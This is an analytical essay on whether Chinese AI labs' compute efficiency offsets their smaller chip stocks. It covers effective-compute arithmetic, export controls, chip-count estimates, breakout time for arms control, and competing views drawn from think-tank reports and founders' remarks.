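# Whether the compute efficiency of Chinese AI labs makes up for their smaller chip stocks

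## Chips, training compute and breakout time

Compute efficiency is the amount of capability that an AI developer gets from a given amount of computing power. It matters in comparing American and Chinese AI because the two countries have fairly similar models, even though China has roughly an eighth of the United States' AI computing power. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts the lead of the American frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others) at only six to nine months. The best-known Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai) have released many of their models with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the parameters and run them.

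The gap may be small because Chinese labs have better methods, learn from the outputs of American models using little compute, or have more chips than outsiders think. The chip shortage may also act slowly and not yet have had its full effect. How much each explanation contributes matters for arms control. If the United States and China ever agree to limit AI development, inspectors will probably count chips, because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Counting them works only to the extent that a country's chip stock indicates what AI it can build.

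### From chips to effective compute

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total FLOP spent on training it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips, and because some chips fail during the run.

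Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic but increases rounding error. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers, though most training did not yet seem to do so when the paper was written.

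Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Each H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as less than one H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts about 1.5 million H20s sold to China and converts them to only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

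Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

A second lab with 25,000 of the same chips gets a quarter of that, about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But its researchers may have found methods that need less arithmetic for the same result. The efficiency multiplier is the factor by which one developer's methods cut the compute needed, compared with another's:

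effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

With a multiplier of 4, the second lab has as much effective compute as the first and should end up with an equally capable model. With a multiplier of 2, it makes up only part of the difference. The multiplier is relative to another developer. It may also vary with model size, since a method that cuts the compute needed to train small models by a factor of four may cut it by more or less for large ones.

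Utilisation and the multiplier are easy to confuse. Raising utilisation from 30% to 45% yields 1.5 times as many FLOP from the same chips. Training compute already includes that gain, so including it in the multiplier too would count it twice. The more serious problem is that outsiders have to infer the multiplier from a model's capabilities and their estimate of its training compute. If a lab trains a model on 50,000 undeclared chips, they will underestimate the compute and overestimate how efficient the lab's methods are.

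### Four uses of one chip stock

No country puts its whole chip stock into one training run. Four kinds of work compete for the same machines:

- Pretraining is the first long phase, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it.
- Post-training covers the later phases that shape the model. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.
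- Experiments are the research and trial runs that tell a lab which methods to use in the final run.
- Inference is running the trained model, whether for paying customers or for the lab's own staff.

These uses don't all need the same hardware. A chip's processing speed usually limits training, IFP explains, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, but it has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for inference. A stock full of H20s is therefore better for serving users than for pretraining, and counting it in H100-equivalents understates its capacity for inference.

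A government or a large company can keep one flagship training run supplied by taking chips from other uses. The 100,000-chip run in the example would take less than 4% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any individual training run. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that national totals are the wrong measure. On that view, analysts should watch whether China can concentrate enough chips for one lab to match the Americans.

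Efficiency seems able to make up for a smaller chip stock in a single training run, but this is less clear in a sustained race. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a larger stock lets a country run more experiments in parallel and deploy more AI systems. Labs also develop efficient methods through experiments, so a lab that gives them up to free chips for one large run may slow its future efficiency gains.

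The American total also overstates what any one lab can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips but use many of them to choose advertisements, rank content and answer searches. Epoch AI cannot say whether cloud rental, AI labs or ordinary products take the largest share of the big owners' chips.

### The two chip stocks

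American export controls explain much of the odd mix of chips in China's stock. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, with thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower connections. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them before the Commerce Department barred these too in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20 until April 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that separate controls on chipmaking equipment have held SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to an older generation of technology. Since December 2024 Washington has also restricted high-bandwidth memory. Policy loosened on 8 December 2025, when the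 Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has about six times the processing power of the H20. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 provided for case-by-case licences, but IFP notes that it gives no method for judging whether a sale would take chips away from American buyers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected H200 sales to ease the Chinese labs' shortage in the short term, though ChinaTalk found the orders unconfirmed and held up between regulators. Renting American chips in data centres outside China remained generally legal throughout. The Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access in November 2026, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

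In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. According to the same report, China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip in China is much weaker than the average chip elsewhere.

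Absolute numbers are less reliable. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, based mostly on sales up to about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's shares imply that about 14 million of those are in the United States and 2 million in China. Both figures are already out of date, though the ratio between them changes more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

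For China alone, ChinaTalk built its estimate from the bottom up, by adding together every route through which Chinese firms get chips:

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
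| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion article also estimated about 2.8 million, based on the computing power that Chinese models need for training and for serving users. The agreement gives some support to the total, but it doesn't help in judging efficiency, because inferring a chip stock from the models requires assuming how efficiently the labs use their chips.

Only part of the 2.8 million is in China, and even less is suitable for training. The largest entry, remote access, is also the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use it for large training runs, because the data centres are too far away. That objection looks weak, since the chips in a training run mostly communicate with one another inside the data centre. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a likelier obstacle. Smuggled chips are the next largest source of doubt. Epoch AI's central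 estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, counting only hardware that physically entered the country. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, which may make large clusters of them hard to keep running.

Chinese-made chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. ChinaTalk's conversion, based on specifications, gives Huawei's Ascend 910C about 0.77 of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who put its actual performance at 60% of an H100's. Connections between chips are part of the problem. Huawei's own networking technology reaches less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and leading Chinese developers have never relied mainly on domestic chips. Some Chinese sites are still large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an operating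 data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 100,000 in the worked example. It has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Published estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute run from three to one to nearly fifty to one, mostly because they count different things. Harithas counts chips regardless of their power and gets three to one (14.3 million against 4.6 million at the end of 2025). King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that Chinese firms will own less than 5% as much compute as American ones in 2026, and that cloud rental could add more than 60% to what they own. IFP's figure of 21 to 49 times covers only chips produced in 2026 and assumes that China neither imports nor smuggles any. For the compute that each country can deploy, Wang's figure is seven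 to one and Parrack's is nine to one. Leaving the remote chips out of ChinaTalk's total for China gives 1.8 million, against about 14 million in the United States, or about eight to one. Eight to one is a reasonable working figure, though ChinaTalk's own "eighth" is China's share of the whole world's compute.

### Breakout time and two kinds of limit

In nuclear arms control, breakout time usually means the time a state would need, after deciding to break its commitments, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The agreement was meant to lengthen it to at least a year, so that other governments could discover a violation and respond before it succeeded. It limited Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and the number of centrifuges enriching uranium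 to about 5,000, all of the oldest type. Analysts could calculate the breakout time fairly simply from the size of the stockpile, the number of centrifuges and the output of each centrifuge.

For AI, breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. Chips take the place of centrifuges, and the models the agreement permits take the place of the uranium stockpile, since they give the state a head start. As a first approximation, doubling a state's chips halves the time it needs, and so does doubling the efficiency of its methods.

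A centrifuge's design largely determines its output, and an inspector can see which design is installed, so it made sense for the Iran agreement to specify the type of centrifuge as well as the number. An inspector can likewise look up a chip's peak speed. But the results of AI training also depend on the efficiency multiplier, which comes from software and researchers' knowledge and can rise during an agreement without anyone installing new chips.

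Negotiators could limit AI compute with a training cap, which applies to a single training run, or a national ceiling, which applies to a country's whole chip stock. Under a training cap of 10^26 FLOP, the first lab in the worked example would violate it because its run uses 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The second lab's run uses 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lab would comply, but its multiplier of 4 means it would still build an equally capable model.

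A cap on training compute limits what labs can do while they comply, but not how fast a country could move once it stopped complying. With no ceiling on chips, the country could lawfully hold 10 million H100s, enough on paper to complete the first lab's run in a day once it decided to cheat. A ceiling of one million H100s would slow it down, but without a training cap the country could lawfully spend a year on a single run and put more than 10^28 FLOP into it.

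Both are limits on hardware and its use, and the Chinese record gives some reason to doubt that hardware alone determines capability. McGuire reports that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a lab whose runs are eight times smaller should be about a year and a half behind if its methods are no better. The Chinese labs are six to nine months behind. This comparison is rough, because their largest runs may not be smaller in the same proportion as China's chip stock, but the difference is large enough to need explaining. One possible explanation is that capability depends on effective compute, which reflects a lab's methods as well as its chips.

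## The case that efficiency makes up for missing chips

The most detailed version of this explanation comes from Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic (2026), in *Inside the Chinese AI labs*. They wrote it in May 2026 after spending a week visiting 14 AI and robotics developers in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. In every meeting, people at the labs said they didn't have enough compute. Azhar and Petrovic nevertheless concluded that the labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as predicted by scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs that relate a model's performance to its training compute and data. Capability has no natural unit, so the claim makes most sense if it means that the labs need only a seventh to a quarter of the compute that the curves imply to reach a given level of capability. Azhar's newsletter,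 Exponential View (2026), calls this an "efficiency moat".

Their argument has four steps:

1. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about as much compute for training as American labs had in mid-2023.
2. If both countries' labs used the same methods, Chinese models should therefore be at least two years behind.
3. Chinese models are only six to eight months behind.
4. So something other than chips makes up most of the difference. The likeliest candidate is efficiency, which Chinese labs have had to pursue because they have so little compute.

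The first step is to estimate how much compute China has for training. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the United States had three times as much total compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. China's total at the end of 2025 was about equal to the American total two years earlier. They then subtract the compute used for inference. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has 100 million daily users, and they estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month by February 2026, against 4,000 trillion for the main American and European providers. If inference takes half of China's compute, what remains for training is close to the American level of mid-2023.

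The inference estimate may be too high. It comes to 300 trillion tokens a day, while China's National Data Administration reported a little over 140 trillion a day for March. If the official number is right, Chinese labs probably have more compute left for training, and their methods are less exceptional than the estimate implies.

For the third step, Azhar and Petrovic cite DeepSeek, which put the lag at three to six months, and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, which put it at eight. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

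The trend may be better evidence than the size of the gap at any one time. If chips alone determined performance, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the compute ratio rose from three to eight. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the gap instead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington tightened its controls. CAISI's estimate is much larger, at eight months, but even that would be a narrowing from 12.

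### Reconstructing the four-to-seven-times estimate

Azhar and Petrovic's own inputs lead to roughly their range by the following route, though they may have taken a different one. If China's compute at the end of 2025 equalled America's two years earlier, and America by then had eight times as much, American compute grew eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. A Chinese model from the end of 2025 was about as good as an American model from six to eight months earlier. At that earlier date, American labs had less than eight times the compute that Chinese labs had at the end of 2025:

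six-month lag: 8 ÷ 2.8^(6/12) ≈ 4.8

eight-month lag: 8 ÷ 2.8^(8/12) ≈ 4.0

So the Chinese labs matched those models with a fifth to a quarter of the compute. Azhar and Petrovic's figure for training compute alone implies a larger efficiency advantage. It puts Chinese training compute at the American level of mid-2023, 22 to 24 months before the date of the matching American models. American compute grew 6.7 to 8 times in that period. Together, the two estimates give a range of four to eight times, close to the published four to seven.

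The lower half of that range is more believable, because the higher estimate subtracts inference from China's compute in 2025 but not from America's. Nearly all American compute went to training in 2023, as Azhar and Petrovic point out, but American labs were serving many users by 2025. If they also gave half their compute to inference, the ratio between the two countries' training compute would return to eight and the multiplier to between four and five. A nine-month lag would reduce the multiplier further, to 3.7.

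Errors in the chip counts could make the efficiency estimate too high or too low. Azhar and Petrovic treat Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, as roughly equal to an H100, whereas Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at about half an H100. The labs would be more efficient than estimated if their chips are weaker than assumed, and less efficient if the count misses smuggled or rented chips. National totals may also understate what individual Chinese labs achieve with their compute. Five companies have most of the training compute in the United States, while in China even the food delivery company Meituan trains its own models, so each lab's share is smaller.

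The calculation only partly accounts for the later release of Chinese models. It uses American compute from six to eight months earlier; otherwise the multiplier would be eight or more. But the estimate relies on scaling laws in which training efficiency is roughly constant, whereas a lab that builds the same model half a year later can use half a year of new methods, whoever invented them. According to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, Epoch AI found that the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At the central rate, an American lab rebuilding its own model six to eight months later would need 50% to 60% of the original compute.

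Dividing four to seven by that general progress leaves a multiplier of about two to four, which is the better figure for comparing the two countries' methods on the same date. That would still be a large advantage, though some of it could come from Chinese labs learning from American models.

### Why scarcity might make labs efficient

The idea that the chip shortage itself produced better methods is older than Azhar and Petrovic's estimate. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared in the week that DeepSeek's R1 model shook American stock markets. It argued that engineers who can always add more chips feel less pressure to use them well. DeepSeek's engineers could not reach the top by adding more chips, so they worked on more efficient training methods. On this account, the export controls redirected Chinese research as well as restricting it.

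Brookings made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, which people still dispute. The best-known figure is $5.6 million for training on about 2,000 H800 chips (World Economic Forum, 2025). In September 2026 three American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek could understate its costs because it had trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

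*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives a more specific example from Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group. Attention, which a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others, takes steeply more compute as the text gets longer. Burke said that Chinese labs found ways to cut those calculations by an order of magnitude because they had less compute, while American labs at first put more compute into the inefficient version.

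The scarcity argument makes economic sense because engineering time can substitute for chips, and a lab that cannot buy more chips at any price should be willing to spend more of its engineers' time on saving compute. But American labs have reasons to save compute too. Azhar and Petrovic themselves note that Microsoft and Anthropic have lost revenue for want of compute, and a 20% saving is worth far more money to a company with a huge fleet of chips. The argument therefore holds only if American labs have neglected worthwhile savings. That is plausible while they are racing to release models and can still get more chips, but less plausible as their own shortages get worse.

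Export controls are also only one reason Chinese labs are short of compute. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285 billion in the United States. Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that the start-ups lacked compute because of limited capital as well as the controls. Fortune (2026) also cites weak demand, because Chinese salaries are lower and employers therefore gain less from automating office work. If money is the tighter constraint for some labs, they would have had to economise on compute even without the controls.

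A chip shortage gives labs a reason to look for efficiency gains, and open publication helps to explain how one lab's gains reach the others. Azhar and Petrovic's main example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024 and which cuts the memory needed for attention by more than 93%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used it about a year later, and Z.ai's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling-2.5 use it too. Xiaomi built its MiMo-V2-Pro with two other efficiency techniques that DeepSeek had published. ByteDance, which has far more money and compute than the other labs, is the main exception to this openness. Know-how also spreads when researchers change employers.

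*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a related feedback loop among users, in which cheap open models attract developers, whose work leads to further improvements and more adoption. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Publishing methods openly spreads compute savings among Chinese labs, but it can't by itself put them ahead of American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers too, and they publish much less about their own methods. An American lab that combines the best published techniques with its own secret ones should be at least as efficient as a Chinese lab. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a lab with little compute can become more efficient: inventing better methods and improving data faster than its rivals, copying their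 innovations, or using their models, for instance to generate training data. Only the first could put it ahead. Chinese labs could sustain a two- to fourfold efficiency advantage only if they invented faster or if American labs were slow to adopt what Chinese labs publish.

Several labs also seem to accept only changes that raise efficiency by at least 20%, according to the summary that the Chinese business site Huxiu attached to its translation of Azhar and Petrovic's article. Such a threshold makes sense when compute is short, because confirming a 2% gain takes many trial runs and every change makes the training system harder to maintain. If the gains don't overlap, eight of 20% multiply to a factor of 4.3 and eleven to 7.4, so a lab could become four to seven times as efficient without any single large breakthrough. However, the rule doesn't show that Chinese labs find more such gains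 than American labs do, and a lab with plenty of compute for experiments can also pursue the smaller ones.

Competition inside China adds to the pressure. Azhar and Petrovic describe engineers who went back to work after leaving a bar at one in the morning, and a lab that kept camp beds for researchers who did not go home. They take low prices as a sign that the labs run their models efficiently as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they consider comparable in some respects to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, costs 11 times as much per input token and 28 times as much per output token. Z.ai claims a gross margin of 50% on GLM-5, which would rule out selling at a loss. But War on the Rocks describes price wars that destroy margins across the Chinese industry, so prices are a poor guide to how much compute the models use.

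The same visits could also support a gloomier view of the shortage. A reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI, who travelled with Azhar and Petrovic, wrote in *A big lesson of my China visit* that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back. Both views can be true, since a lab may use its chips unusually well and still achieve less than it could with more of them.

### Kimi K3 and the belief in a compute advantage

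In July 2026 Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, days after the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Early assessments rated K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that export controls and the enormous American investments in data centres rest on the single assumption that computing power determines capability. If a small lab with good judgement can greatly reduce the compute needed for a frontier model, owning most of the world's chips gives much less protection than American governments and investors have assumed. Somaia's example was Mooncake, a software system that Moonshot built because it had too few chips.

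The assumption did shape policy. McGuire recalled in Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that the Biden administration expected scaling laws to hold, so that more computing power would mean better AI. He added that other advances were happening at the same time, so the official theory was less absolute than the one Somaia attacks. Kimi K3 is a much bigger problem for the view that compute alone determines how good AI is than for the view that compute matters a great deal alongside other things.

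Other reactions gave Somaia partial support. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said a very talented team had made up for much of the compute deficit through its research on reinforcement learning, model design and data. But he also pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent processors abroad. K3 is evidence of efficiency only if Moonshot trained it with much less compute than its American equivalents used, and rented chips make that hard for outsiders to establish. K3 is also a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

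K3 is also not especially cheap to run. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, judged it equal in coding sessions to the best public models of early 2026 but found that it used many tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured K3's average cost at $0.94 a task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Somaia accepted that a small lab might be able to build a frontier model but not afford to serve it.

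### A smaller lead than the chip count suggests

If the view is right, a chip count overstates the American lead. Chinese labs would have an efficiency multiplier of two to four after accounting for general progress, so eight times as many chips would give the United States only two to four times as much effective compute.

Export controls would then produce a shorter lead than their designers intended, and the lead might not last. Brookings expected China eventually to make its own leading-edge chips, which would give its labs plentiful compute in addition to the methods they had developed when compute was scarce.

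## The case that the larger chip stock still decides

Other analysts accept that Chinese labs have found real savings but expect the United States to gain more from them. Better methods get more out of every chip, so once everyone knows a method, the lab with the most chips benefits most. American labs can copy DeepSeek's methods and use them on a chip stock that DeepSeek can't match. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* made this argument in 2025.

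If Chinese methods are four times as efficient, an eightfold American advantage in chips gives only a twofold advantage in effective compute. Once American labs adopt the same methods, their advantage in effective compute returns to eightfold.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The usual statement of the idea comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They separate two effects of more efficient training:

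- The access effect: reaching a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given amount of compute yields better performance, so the developers with the most compute reach levels that nobody has reached before.

They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe applied it to methods that need less training data.

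One improvement normally produces both effects at once. Suppose labs in Country A can put 8 × 10^26 FLOP into a training run and labs in Country B can put in 10^26. Then a new method, available to both, doubles their efficiency multipliers from 1 to 2:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Effective compute before the new method | 8 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
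| Effective compute after it | 16 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Suppose capability X takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and capability Y takes 16 × 10^26. Before the new method, Country A had X and nobody had Y. Afterwards, Country B has X (the access effect) and Country A has Y (the performance effect). Country B needs three more doublings of effective compute to reach Y. If Country A gets the same doublings, it will have 128 × 10^26 FLOP by then.

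The method doubles the absolute gap, from 7 × 10^26 to 14 × 10^26, and in that sense helps the larger stock more, but the ratio is still eight to one. The ratio is the better guide to how far apart the models are, because each step in capability tends to take a multiple of the previous compute. A shared method therefore doesn't let Country B catch up, but the example gives no reason to think Country B falls further behind. Pilz and colleagues add that the leader's advantage shrinks if the returns to compute diminish quickly.

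The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that every developer gets every improvement, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions favours the leaders, who have raised their spending fastest and can keep their discoveries secret. Dropping the third favours the followers, who can pay to use a leader's model, download it if its weights are open, or steal it.

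### Chinese founders on the chip shortage

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, described the performance effect at a lab with fewer chips. According to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), he told investors in May 2026 that lower costs let DeepSeek train larger models. Efficiency therefore doesn't reduce its demand for chips. DeepSeek sizes its models to the chips it has and buys every chip it can get at a reasonable price.

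The record of this meeting spread online in July. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek had not confirmed it, but 李 and 温 found an institutional investor in DeepSeek that vouched for it. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round.

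Liang attributed every visible difference from the United States, including differences in talent, to computing power. He estimated that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token), compared with tens of billions in China's largest. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research, and DeepSeek couldn't afford it even with all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it had just raised. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

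He also said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind on about a twentieth of the American compute. This sounds like remarkable efficiency, but the delay may explain most of it. Training compute at the frontier grows 4.2-fold a year by McGuire's figure, and Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress is worth another factor of 2.8. Together they raise the frontier's effective compute about twelvefold a year, which gives DeepSeek an efficiency multiplier of:

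12-month lag: 20 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.7

18-month lag: 20 ÷ 12^1.5 ≈ 0.5

On these numbers, DeepSeek's methods are about as efficient as American methods of the same date. But this evidence is weak because Liang was speaking loosely. In the longer record, 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, he also mentions lags of six months and two years. A six-month lag would imply a multiplier of nearly six.

In December 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, also complained about limited computing power. He gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named computing power as the biggest constraint on it, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. He said a redesign had already made M4 55 times as efficient in two months.

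These statements are good evidence that more chips would help, but weaker evidence about how far efficiency has already made up for the shortage. Founders have reasons to blame hardware, and Liang was talking to people whose money he needed to buy it. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he also claimed that Chinese labs have a lasting cost advantage because American labs don't have to economise and so never learn to.

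### Published methods and secret ones

The argument for the larger stock depends on Chinese methods reaching American labs. DeepSeek has made this easy by describing nearly all of its innovations in detail, and CSIS reported that American firms were already adopting them in early 2025. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use these discoveries to train more powerful models on their hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, unless they had already made similar breakthroughs privately. According to CSIS, these labs had already made some of the breakthroughs, but others were new. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the RAND commentary and the 2023 paper, so the commentary is not independent support for the two-effects model.

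Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* likewise predicted that developers outside China would respond by building bigger models rather than cutting their compute budgets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also said that companies across the industry put the money they save into training smarter models.

Chinese labs now learn much less from what American labs publish than they once did. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Since then, American methods have reached other labs mainly when researchers change jobs, someone leaks the methods or another lab rediscovers them.

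But some Chinese methods are less useful on American hardware. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's techniques suit chips with slow connections, such as the H800. American labs have faster connections, so they have less to gain from these techniques. DeepInfer, which DeepSeek released as open source on 1 December 2026, runs models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which American labs have little reason to use.

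Chinese labs may also stop publishing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observed in May that they seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. A lab can withhold a model's weights and still publish its methods, but the commercial motive for secrecy applies to both. Liang told investors that openness costs DeepSeek nothing because its prices are too low for outside firms to undercut when they run its models. Outside firms could more easily undercut a lab that wanted much higher margins. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their methods, American labs would take longer to copy them, and any Chinese efficiency advantage would last longer.

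### Chips for experiments and for users

A larger chip stock may also help a lab find better methods. RAND compares training a model to a chemical experiment in which researchers try many mixtures and discard most of them. DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure covers only the final pretraining run of its V3 model, as CSIS notes, and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute" and expects the advantage to compound as AI models do more of the research. Liang thought the shortage also held back researchers, because they learn less when they run fewer experiments.

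This argument conflicts with the idea that scarcity makes labs inventive. CSIS notes that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was already obsessed with computing efficiency before the export controls, because high-frequency traders compete on speed. RAND argues that if less compute led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field. That test is unfair, because nobody claims that a lab with hardly any chips would do best, and a moderate shortage could still push researchers towards useful problems. Some research also needs very little compute. Liang said that DeepSeek's work on continual learning, in which models keep learning after training, needs ideas far more than chips.

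CSIS makes a stronger objection, that the export controls enlarged the American chip stock even if they also pushed Chinese labs to improve their methods. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so a chip it didn't sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

Serving users also takes chips. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand was close to the limit of its capacity, and many users found the model noticeably slower than its American rivals, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. DeepSeek had to stop new sign-ups in early 2025. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely. American labs also run short, and OpenAI limited the use of GPT-4.5 because it didn't have enough chips. Companies lose customers and revenue in such shortages,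 but a government set on breaking an agreement could suspend public AI services.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper uses these arguments to forecast two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, Chinese models stay within a few months of the frontier, and Chinese companies win customers abroad with cheaper systems.

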